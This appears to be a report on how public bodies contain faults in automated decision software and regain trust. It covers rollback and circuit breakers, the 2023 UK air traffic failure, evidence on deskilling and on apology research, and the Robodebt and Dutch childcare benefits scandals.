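If an update introduced the fault, the quickest way to contain it is often to roll back to the previous version. In *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, Sandeep Pokkunuri of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, explains that the most common obstacle is a change in how programs store or exchange data. For example, if the faulty update also began saving dates in a new format, the old version couldn't read claims saved since then, so reinstalling it would cause new errors.

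AWS avoids this by splitting such a change into two updates. The first lets every server read both formats but keeps them writing the old one. After a few days, once engineers have checked that every server has the first update, the second makes the servers write the new format. Engineers can safely undo the second update because the previous version can read both formats. They also rehearse the rollback on test servers before the real update.

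A circuit breaker contains a fault automatically. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for software developers, describes it as a component between a program and a service the program depends on. Suppose the benefits software requests earnings figures from a payroll service. The breaker has three states:

- Closed is the normal state. Requests go through, and the breaker counts recent failures.
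- Open is the state after too many failures within a set period. The breaker blocks every request, so the benefits software doesn't waste time waiting for replies. It can save the blocked requests and send them later.
- Half-open follows when a timer runs out. The breaker lets a few requests through as a test. If they all succeed, it closes. If any fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

Admitting only a few requests also protects a recovering service from a sudden flood of work. Microsoft recommends a manual override for services whose recovery time varies a lot.

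A circuit breaker reacts only to failures that a program can detect, such as a missing reply. A wrongful refusal arrives on time and in the right format, so the breaker counts it as a success. The office could connect a breaker to its audit alarm, but a handful of test requests would be far too few to justify closing it, because software that is wrong 10% of the time still gets five decisions in a row right 59% of the time.

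### Working without the software

If staff can decide only 500 of the 2,000 claims that arrive each day by hand, a three-day outage leaves 4,500 waiting. Even if the software then handles every new claim, the same staff need nine more days to clear the backlog.

Nine days is optimistic, because it assumes staff have nothing else to do. If they resume checking the 200 complicated claims that arrive each day, they have time for only 300 from the queue, and clearing it takes 15 days. A three-day fault may therefore leave the last claimant in the queue waiting more than two weeks.

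In Woods's terms, the office is saturated from the first morning. Staff can't avoid a queue, but they can decide who waits. For example, they could start with people who have no other income and send provisional payments to existing claimants whose circumstances haven't changed. They need to agree on these rules in advance because they won't have time to debate them once the office is saturated.

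### The UK air traffic control failure of 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the system that processes flight plans for UK airspace shut down. NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control, ran the system. The UK's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), appointed an independent panel to investigate. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the panel's final report, traces the shutdown to a single valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris.

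The software searched for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace and selected DVL, the code for Deauville in France. But DVL is also the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which was the DVL in the airline's original plan. The aircraft therefore seemed to leave UK airspace before entering it. The software treated this as a critical error and shut down, as its designers intended, to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers.

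The backup then took over, received the same plan and shut down too. The sequence took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software on the same kind of hardware, so it had the same weakness as a vote among identical copies.

Restarting didn't help either, because the message system that fed the software removed a plan from its queue only after the software had processed it. Each time engineers restored the connection, the message system sent the same plan again.

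Without the software, NATS could process about 60 flight plans an hour instead of the usual 800 in a busy period. Controllers had four hours of stored flight data, and staff used the manual terminals mainly to keep it accurate for aircraft already in the air. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00 and had cut the limit to 30 by 13:00. The panel found no reports of safety incidents caused by the failure.

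| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems shut down |
| 11:47 | The on-call engineer arrives on site |
| 12:39 | NATS engineers confer with the supplier |
| 13:26 | The software successfully processes test flight plans |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to ease the limits on traffic |
| 18:03 | The last limits end |

Much of the delay came from how NATS organised its response. Nobody was in overall charge of the incident. The on-call engineer first tried to fix the system remotely, then took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS followed its procedure for calling in more senior help, so its own design expert joined after more than three hours and the supplier after more than four. The supplier estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes of being contacted.

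Automatic processing was out for just under six hours, but some passengers didn't complete their journeys until the following weekend. The CAA estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 people. Airlines cancelled the flights of about 300,000 passengers, another 95,000 had delays of more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter ones. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

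NATS told the panel that matching 80% of the software's capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff during the seven busiest months, at £10.75 million a year. Seven to nine years of that spending would equal the cost of the 2023 failure. NATS also argued that so much manual entry would cause more errors and put safety at risk. The panel agreed that the extra staff were not justified, but recommended looking for cheaper ways to keep more flights moving.

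The stronger criticism is of the software's design. The panel thought the software should have been able to set the troublesome plan aside and carry on. NATS replied that the software had no way to determine whether there was one bad plan or many. This is a real difficulty, but a circuit breaker deals with it by counting failures. The software could have passed the first bad plan to staff and shut down only if several more followed.

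An addendum to the review supports the panel. In June 2024, NATS discovered that the 2018 version of the software would have sent this plan to staff and continued processing the others. The supplier had left out the necessary check when it rewrote the program in 2021, and NATS didn't know the check had existed.

### Can people still do the work by hand?

A fallback that depends on people also depends on their skills, which may fade if software does most of the work. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After introducing the AI, the centres used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in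 the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Share that found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and he suspects that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

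The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The patients also differed somewhat in age, sex and reason for referral. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether busier doctors had hurried. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warns that factors other than AI may explain the result.

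In the study, even examinations that used the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% found before it arrived, which adds to the doubt. That difference may be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if a heavier workload or a change in patients had lowered detection across the board. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

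The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's contrary findings "a reassuring signal". The Polish result is therefore a good reason to measure unaided skill, but it is weak evidence of how much skill people lose.

Even a modest loss matters in a saturated office. If caseworkers become a fifth slower at deciding claims without the software, their capacity falls from 500 a day to 400. A three-day outage then leaves a backlog of 4,800 claims instead of 4,500, and clearing it by hand takes 12 days instead of nine. This is only an illustration, since the Polish study measured what doctors found, not how fast they worked.

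Liu and colleagues recommend practising without the AI and stress that a fallback has to work when time is short and the most helpful colleague is busy. The benefits office could have one team a week decide 100 claims without seeing the software's recommendations. The software would still handle everything else, so no queue would form, and managers would know how many claims staff can currently decide by hand.

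### Finding the cause and correcting decisions

Engineers need to know enough about a fault to return the system safely, which may be much less than a full explanation. NATS restored its service once the supplier had isolated the flight plan, and then added a filter to block similar ones. It learned about the missing check ten months later. The benefits office could bring its software back once engineers can reproduce the wrong refusals and show that the repair stops them. If they can't reproduce the fault, they can't tell whether they have fixed it. A later inquiry can examine why nobody caught the error.

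A rollback or repair changes only future decisions. If the faulty update ran for two days, the office made 4,000 decisions with it, and 400 of them were wrong. Checking all 4,000 by hand would take eight days. Engineers can shorten the check by running the same claims through the repaired software and looking for those that one version approved and the other refused, since one of the two decisions must be wrong.

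Suppose the repaired version still makes the 120 errors that the software would have made before the update. The faulty and repaired versions then disagree on 280 claims, which caseworkers can review in less than a day. Comparing the versions won't reveal the other 120 errors, because both make them, so audits and appeals have to find these as usual.

Caseworkers should review refusals first, since those claimants may have no money. The engineers can't do any of this unless the office has kept the original inputs, because a claimant's record may have changed since the decision.

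### How much evidence does a return need?

In shadow running, the repaired software decides real claims, but the office doesn't act on its decisions. Staff are already deciding 500 claims a day by hand as the fallback, so the office can compare the software's decisions with theirs. A second caseworker should settle any disagreements, as in the reviews of overrides. Staff may be deciding urgent claims first, so engineers should add a random selection of other claims to the comparison.

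Suppose the office wants to know whether the error rate is below 5%, where accepting decisions unchecked costs less than checking them. If the software is wrong with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5% error rate, the chance of 59 correct decisions in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, and with a higher error rate it is smaller still. Statisticians call such a run evidence, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%.

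Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p* takes ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) cases without an error, or roughly 3/*p*. For an error rate below 1%, that is 299 cases.

Software restored to its normal error rate of 3% would pass a 59-case test that allows no errors only 17% of the time (0.97⁵⁹). The office would usually keep good software out of service and leave claimants waiting for no good reason. It could avoid this by testing more cases and allowing some errors.

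| Test | Chance of passing if 3% of decisions are wrong | If 5% are wrong | If 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors in 59 cases | 17% | 5% | 0.2% |
| At most 4 errors in 100 | 82% | 44% | 2% |
| At most 10 errors in 336 | 57% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| At most 38 errors in 1,000 | 94% | 4% | under 0.1% |

The number of cases to test depends on which error rates the office needs to tell apart. If it only needs to rule out the old fault, with its 10% error rate, 100 cases are enough. To distinguish 3% from 5%, it needs about 1,000. At 5 units each, checking 1,000 cases costs 5,000 units, less than the office loses in a day by accepting all the software's answers at 90% accuracy. The checks also take staff two days. If the software stays out of service meanwhile, the queue grows by another 3,000 claims, so engineers should first test it on any recent claims whose right answers the office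 already knows.

Passing the 59-case test means less if engineers can repeat it until the software passes. Software that is wrong 5% of the time has about a one in five chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The office should therefore limit the number of attempts and require an explanation for each failure.

A random sample can also miss a fault confined to a small group, such as the earlier one affecting people with two jobs. Software that still got half of their claims wrong would pass the 1,000-case test about 45% of the time. Engineers should separately test at least 100 claims from people with two jobs.

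### Returning in stages

Even a good test can miss something, so the office might start by letting the software decide only 10% of new claims. Brooker (2022) explains in a blog post on software releases that a gradual release doesn't make a fault less likely, but limits the damage if there is one. This works only if engineers wait long enough between steps and look for signs of trouble. In ordinary software updates, engineers typically replace no more than 33% of the servers at a time so the rest can carry the load, according to AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies*.

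Brooker's point about looking for trouble implies that a limited return protects claimants only if the office audits a larger share of the decisions. Suppose the repaired software is still wrong 10% of the time, and the audit alarm needs 67 audited cases to detect this. If the office keeps auditing one decision in 50, it audits four a day during the limited return and takes 17 days to detect the problem. By then the software has made about 235 more errors than it should have, the same number as if it had returned at full scale. If the office instead keeps auditing 40 decisions a day, the alarm sounds in under two days, after about 23 extra errors.

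The queue limits how long the office can stay at this stage. When the software decides 10% of new claims, 1,800 a day are left for staff, who can decide only 500, so the queue grows by 1,300 people a day. The queue stops growing only when the software decides at least 75% of claims. A cautious office therefore does most of its testing before the limited return and moves quickly through the early stages.

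It can also bring the software back first for simple claims, on which the software rarely made mistakes. Each day, staff would decide the 200 complicated claims and have time for 300 from the queue. The software could take over the complicated claims after passing a separate test on them.

A full return should wait until staff have cleared the queue and corrected the affected decisions. NATS ended its conference calls with airlines and airports at 15:00 on the day of the failure, three hours before it lifted the last limits on traffic. Almost all the airlines and airports that the panel interviewed criticised this, because they still had aircraft and crews in the wrong places. Bristol Airport recorded the last effects a week later.

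## Do apologies, explanations and promises restore trust?

Apologies, explanations and promises restore a little trust on average, but perhaps too little to matter in practice. *Repairing Trust in Robots?* (Esterwood and Robert, 2025) combined 22 experiments with 3,763 participants to compare the effect of messages such as apologies after a robot's failure with the effect of no message. Apologies and explanations worked best, according to *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025). The overall effect was statistically significant, but Esterwood considers it too small to be useful.

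Psychologists often call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small. If the effect were that size, a random person who had received a message would have about a 56% chance of reporting more trust than a random person who had not. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

### The usual messages and why they might work

Esterwood and Robert (2022) define trust repair as an effort to restore trust after a real or perceived violation, and list its four usual forms. The examples here are invented.

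| Message | What the benefits office might write | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "We are sorry that we stopped your payments." | It expresses regret and admits that the claimant deserved better |
| Denial | "Our software worked. Your employer sent us the wrong figures." | People who believe it will blame something else |
| Explanation | "An update misread the dates on some payslips." | People learn the cause and can judge whether the failure will recur |
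| Promise | "We will check every refusal by hand until June." | People have a reason to expect better, and can hold the office to it |

Many real messages mix apologies, explanations and promises. In a review of research on apologies by AI, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) point out that apologies between people can carry information as well as emotional support.

The right message depends on what went wrong. In a failure of competence, the system couldn't do its job, as when software misreads payslips. In a failure of integrity, someone broke a principle they were expected to keep, as when officials know about the misreading but let the resulting refusals continue because they save money. Explaining a failure of competence points to something engineers can fix, but an honest explanation of a failure of integrity may confirm the claimant's worst suspicion.

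*Trust violations due to error or choice* supports this distinction. In this 2025 experiment, participants ran into a hazard while working with a human or robotic partner. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the error restored every aspect of trust measured, while explaining the choice restored belief in the partner's ability but not in its goodwill or integrity. The results were the same for human and robotic partners.

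People may still accept a system's deliberate choice if the reason is good enough. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game in which a robot teammate refused to help them for 30 seconds. Half were told only that it was busy, and the other half that it first had to help someone leave the building. Trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5 in both groups. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 7.89 among people who were given the reason and 6.21 among the rest. This difference would not have shown up in a survey taken immediately after the refusal.

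### Messages about AI advice

Pareek and colleagues tested messages from an AI adviser on 300 people, half of whom identified shapes and half animals. Some images were familiar, such as a rectangle or a cat, and others were obscure or invented, so participants could check only some of the AI's advice. The AI was right on 80% of the first ten images, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, each participant received an apology, a denial, a promise, a notice that the AI's model had been updated, or no message.

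On a seven-point scale, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals during the bad spell. The table, derived from the comparisons in the paper, shows how much each group's final trust differed from that of people who received no message, after allowing for participants' earlier trust.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
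| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The AI performed equally well in every group, so either the messages or chance must have caused these differences. Chance is unlikely to explain the result for the update notice, which did significantly better than no message in both tasks. The evidence for the apology is weaker. It did significantly better than the denial, but the paper lists no significant difference between it and no message.

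Participants' comments help explain the order. Some thought the AI regretted its mistakes, while others dismissed the apology because a machine has no feelings. Promises seemed empty to people who assumed the AI had already been doing its best. The denial looked deceptive to people who had just watched the AI misidentify common shapes. The update notice gave participants a faulty model as a plausible cause of the mistakes, and a reason to think somebody had dealt with it.

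In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025), 68 people saw a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, including a wrong answer to the third. Each participant had one of three aids: confidence scores, an explanation of what the model could do, or a way to give feedback. Trust dropped immediately after the error and then recovered equally in all three groups, but far more slowly than participants' ratings of the answers' reliability. Because there was no group without an aid, the experiment can't show whether any of the aids helped. With only about 23 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate difference between them.

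*Can “AI” Repair Trust* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025) compared several ways of repairing trust after a chatbot's error with no repair. Trust was higher among people who received an apology, an explanation of the particular answer, or a set of alternatives showing what would have changed the answer. Asking users questions didn't help. The apology and the explanations had similar effects on trust, but they may affect behaviour differently. TU Dortmund reports, in a summary of an experiment with the same strategies and 261 participants, that explanations led more people to keep using the chatbot.

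### Keeping trust and regaining it

A message that prevents people from losing trust may not help those who have already lost it. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), people delivered medicines in a simulated hospital, either by sending a robot on its own or by steering it themselves. The robot succeeded in 75% of the deliveries it made alone and displayed a message after each failure.

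The researchers fitted a model in which a person's trust is either high or low. They used it to infer the level of trust from the person's choices and to estimate how likely each event is to change that level.

| What happened | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, then a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
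| Failure, then an apology and a promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, then a denial | 88% | 0% |

In the model, one success did more to restore trust than any message. The long explanation was the best message for people with low trust, and the denial was best at keeping trust high. But the estimates come from 16 people with 60 deliveries each. Even if they had always sent the robot, it would have failed about 240 times, or 60 times per message if the four were equally common. The 10% for long explanations may therefore depend on a few changes in trust. Every failure was followed by a message, so the table can't be used to compare how well a denial and silence preserve trust.

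The long explanations also went beyond the cause of the problem. One attributed it to a smudge on the robot's cameras, then added that a member of staff had cleaned the lens and that the problem wouldn't happen again. This closely resembles the update notice in Pareek and colleagues' experiment. In both studies, the message that restored the most trust included news of a repair, and that news may matter more than the explanation.

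The two studies seem to disagree about denial, but participants in the delivery experiment could not check whether a robot was right to blame the room information it had received. Pareek and colleagues' participants had seen the mistakes for themselves. Neither study found that denial restored lost trust. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a small online study with 37 participants, people thought AI agents that accepted blame were more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others.

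### Why the results conflict

Before the meta-analysis, Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three in which it didn't. Denials and promises have also had mixed results, although *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) reports that justifications, promises and denials all worked.

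Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, try to explain these effects by how people process a message. Mangalindan and colleagues, who include Rovira, use the model's distinction between "central" and "peripheral" strategies. Central strategies give detailed, relevant information that takes effort to absorb, while peripheral ones are simpler and quicker to process. On this view, a page about payslip dates might reassure a caseworker with time to read it but not one with forty claims waiting, who might respond better to a short apology.

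This is plausible, but the delivery results only partly fit it. Mangalindan and colleagues class both kinds of explanation as central, and denial and the apology with a promise as peripheral. The two peripheral messages were the best and the worst at keeping trust high, so the distinction can't explain the difference between them. That difference may have more to do with who took the blame.

Small samples, rather than psychological differences, may explain some of the conflicting results. The studies in the meta-analysis had 171 participants on average. If an experiment of that size gives half its participants a message and the other half none, and the true difference between the groups is 0.2 standard deviations, it has about a one in four chance of finding a significant result. Detecting that difference four times out of five would take nearly 400 people in each group. Researchers could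 therefore test the same message ten times and get several significant results and more non-significant ones.

Studies of trust repair also measure different things. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on simulated construction tasks. After a failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People regained 44% of their lost trust in one task and 38% in the other. Most of the gain was in their answers to questions about how the robot interacted and communicated, with less in their answers about its competence. A single trust score would not show this difference, but a caseworker deciding whether to check a claim needs to know how competent the system is.

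### Repeated failures and broken promises

An apology tends to lose its effect if the failure keeps happening. In Esterwood and Robert's *Three Strikes and You are Out!* (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made several mistakes and followed them with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. The World Economic Forum (2023) reports that none of these messages had fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after the third mistake. Webb and colleagues suggest a further reason may be that the next mistake came before trust had time to recover. In their own game, the benefit of an explanation appeared only gradually.

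Promises carry an additional risk, because if the system errs again, people have both the new error and the broken promise to hold against it. *WSM-Aware HRI*, a 2026 paper on repairing robots' failures, cites research in which a robot that broke a promise lost more trust than one that had used a simpler repair.

The benefits office could easily make this mistake if managers promised that the repaired software won't make wrong decisions. At 97% accuracy, a caseworker who handles 40 claims a day has about a 70% chance of encountering an error on the first day. The office would do better to promise something within its control, such as auditing 40 decisions every day and publishing the results. It could keep that promise even if an audit found three errors.

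### Should a message try to raise trust?

Most of these experiments measure success by how much trust increases, which makes sense only if the system is trustworthy. An apology that persuades caseworkers to stop checking faulty software leads to misuse.

The delivery experiment may have had this problem. Participants gained 50 points when the robot succeeded, lost 100 when it failed and gained 30 when they steered it themselves. With a 75% success rate, sending the robot earned 12.5 points on average (0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100), less than half of what steering earned. The robot would have needed a success rate of about 87% to match steering. Judged by the delivery score alone, the denial was best at keeping people using the robot when they would have scored more by steering. But steering also took effort, which might have justified some use of the robot.

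A separate objection is that denials can deceive. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot was at fault, but see no ethical problem if the denial is true. A benefits office could fairly tell claimants that an employer had sent the wrong figures, but it would mislead them if it left out that its own checks should have caught the error.

An apology can also mislead people about who is sorry. *Beyond bullshit*, a philosophical paper on language-model chatbots, argues that they lack the agency a real apology requires and only echo what people write when they apologise. Pareek and colleagues found that a few lines of apology led some participants to attribute regret to an AI. This objection doesn't apply to an apology from the official who approved the update, who can feel regret and answer for the decision. It also doesn't apply to the factual part of an automated message.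 In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people compared chatbots' apologies and generally preferred those that explained the error to rote or empathic ones, although preferring an apology doesn't necessarily mean trusting the chatbot that gives it.

The best defence of repair messages is that accurate information helps people decide when to rely on a system. In the earlier example, a fault makes the software wrong on half of the 40 daily claims from people with two jobs. Staff who know only that something went wrong can accept every claim, which costs 7,880 a day, or check every claim, which costs 10,000. If the office explains which claims the fault affects, staff can check those 40 and accept the rest, which costs 6,080.

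That explanation should lower trust in the system for one kind of claim and raise or preserve it for the others. If researchers asked caseworkers for one overall trust rating, they might see no change and conclude that the explanation had failed. They could avoid this by measuring reliance on right and wrong advice separately.

Staff also have to consider whether they would have received the same message if the repair had failed. Suppose a caseworker thinks there is a 50% chance that the repair failed and accuracy is still 90%, and the office always announces success when a repair works. An announcement then lowers the chance of a remaining fault to 9% if the office also announces success after 10% of failed repairs, but only to 44% if it does so after 80% of them.

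Staff can sensibly stop checking once the chance of a remaining fault falls below 29%. If they start out thinking a repair is as likely to have failed as to have worked, the announcement of a fix brings the chance that low only if the office would announce fewer than 40% of its unsuccessful repairs as fixes. An office that announces a fix after every incident, whatever the tests show, gives its staff no reason to stop checking. Publishing the results of shadow running would give them much better evidence.

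### People with something to lose

The participants in these experiments had little at stake. Pareek and colleagues paid people four dollars for a task that took about 14 minutes, and the people in the delivery experiment lost only points. Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, but someone who sees an AI confuse two animals has little to lose. A claimant who misses a rent payment because their claim was wrongly refused is still harmed after the apology arrives.

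The experiments may overstate or understate what messages can do. People may forgive a simulated robot more readily than an office that stopped their income. But a participant has only a few sentences and perhaps ten more decisions to judge by, whereas an office can support its message with months of audit results and corrected payments. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), an online experiment with repeated violations, compensation did more to repair trust than the other strategies. Compensation would probably matter more when the losses are real, as they are for people wronged by a public body.

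The findings apply better to caseworkers than to claimants. Caseworkers, like most of the participants, receive repeated advice, can check some of it and don't personally bear the main loss. Claimants may see one decision a year and can't choose another benefits office. Some believe, rightly or wrongly, that the refusals were deliberate, so they see the failure as one of integrity.

Even a serious fault may affect too few claimants for an office to find out which message restores their trust. The two-day fault in the benefits software changed 280 decisions, but a comparison of messages would need nearly 800 people to detect a small effect reliably.

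## How can a public body regain trust after its system has wronged people?

A public body that has wronged people still has power over them after it fixes the fault. They may depend on it for their income, and it may still hold money it took from them. Under its Robodebt scheme, for example, the Australian government unlawfully claimed that hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients owed it money, and the Dutch tax authority wrongly reclaimed childcare benefits from tens of thousands of parents. Both governments were still working through compensation claims in late 2026.

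### How Robodebt created debts

In Australia, a person's income support depends on what they earn each fortnight. The tax office knew only what an employer had paid them over a longer period, often a financial year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, used to treat a mismatch between the tax figures and a person's declarations as a reason to investigate. Its officers checked about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for details where necessary.

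The scheme replaced most of this work with software, which asked people to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights and charged them for any benefit they would not have been entitled to on those averages. A Royal Commission investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces much of the overview of its report.

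Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends 13 fortnights on benefits with no income. They earn 26,000 dollars for the year, so averaging assigns 1,000 dollars to every fortnight. In this simplified example, the full benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 200.

| For each fortnight on benefits | Income | Benefit due | Benefit paid | Debt |
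|---|---|---|---|---|
| What really happened | 0 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| After averaging | 1,000 | 200 | 600 | 400 |

Over 13 fortnights, averaging creates a debt of $5,200 for a person who owes nothing, and the scheme's 10% penalty raises it to $5,720. Averaging also understates what they earned while working, but that doesn't reduce the debt, because they claimed no benefit in those fortnights.

Someone who earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and hid it while on benefits for half the year, would have the same yearly total and really would owe 5,200. The department couldn't tell the two people apart from the tax figure alone. Payslips would show the difference, but the department now expected recipients to produce them for periods up to five years earlier, even though it had told people on its website to keep them for six months.

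Many people never replied. The department wrote to old addresses and left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would respond online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% made contact. Others logged on and confirmed the yearly total, which was correct, without knowing that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging in calculating the debts of 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

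### Why it took so long to stop

Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A note to ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later didn't mention averaging and said no legislation was required.

The department launched the full online system in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. Within months, news outlets were reporting many plainly wrong debts. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* shows that staff had been raising concerns too. The 2015 pilot had already implied that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into Robodebt in 2017, officials concealed critical information and presented the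 scheme as lawful.

A tribunal could overturn individual debts, but the department kept averaging for everyone else. According to The Canberra Times, the tribunal was not satisfied with averaged debts in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114. The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. Most of the people the scheme affected were reviewed after that. The Australian Government cites 681,292 reviews from early 2017 onwards.

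BTW Media recounts that the scheme ended in November 2019, when the government conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato that averaging alone could not lawfully establish a debt. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million from 381,000 of them. Federal Court judge Beach (2026) gives these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* and also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

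### Robodebt's two settlements

In 2020 the government cancelled every debt based on averaging, and Scott Morrison, who had agreed to develop the scheme as a minister, apologised as prime minister. Australia's financial regulator gives a short chronology (APRA, 2024). The government refunded 746 million dollars. In 2022, victims received a further 112 million from a class action.

The Royal Commission later made public thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had not seen when they agreed to that settlement. Some of the documents suggested that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Two victims sought to appeal, and in June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement with up to 475 million dollars in compensation, on top of the earlier sum.

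Under Australia's robodebt class action settlement, people who lost money to debts based wholly on averaging can take a fixed payment of 1,750 dollars without proving any harm. Those who paid nothing can take 1,000 dollars if they show that the debt caused them some loss. Anyone in either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which is capped at 50,000 dollars for psychiatric illness. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, Services Australia expects the fixed payments to run until March 2027 and the individual ones to start only in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

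The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* (2025) puts total redress at about 2.4 billion dollars. This includes about a billion dollars in cancelled debts that the government had never collected. Refunds and compensation come to about 1.33 billion.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the final amount later. Its software scored applications for the risk of error, partly by whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and sent those with the highest scores to officials. Much of the harm came from the officials' own rules. If a parent could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit.

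Suppose childcare costs 10,000 euros, the benefit covers 80% of it, and a parent can prove they paid all but 500 euros. Under a proportionate rule, the authority would reclaim 400 euros (80% of 500), but under the all-or-nothing rule it used, it would reclaim the full 8,000. In fraud investigations, the authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, without evidence against each family.

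In a 2017 memo, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly in one such group of cases and should compensate the parents. The Dutch National Ombudsman also called for compensation that year. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years before abandoning it in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

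Over eight benefit years, the authority reclaimed or withheld more than 200,000 euros from a mother of three, some of it rightly, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. The authority also deducted her debts from her housing and health benefits. In 2017 it began taking part of her wages, which left her 1,359 euros a month out of a gross salary of about 3,718. She says she lost two homes because of the debts, and the state did not dispute this.

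About 69,000 people applied for redress by the deadline at the end of 2023, and the government recognised over 43,000 of them as victims. Each gets back the money wrongly taken and at least 30,000 euros in compensation, according to the government announcement *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). By February 2026 all of them had received a full assessment, and about 7,400 were objecting to theirs.

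Parents who lost more, such as a job or a home, can claim extra compensation. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that about 19,000 had done so by March 2026 and 3,300 had been paid. About 9,000 were waiting for a committee that would have needed 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to choose between two quicker routes.

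### Stopping collection at once

Both governments kept taking money after the first serious doubts arose. Under Robodebt, people on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department began deducting the debt from their payments. The Dutch mother's employer was still handing over part of her wages in 2022, a year after the government resigned over the scandal.

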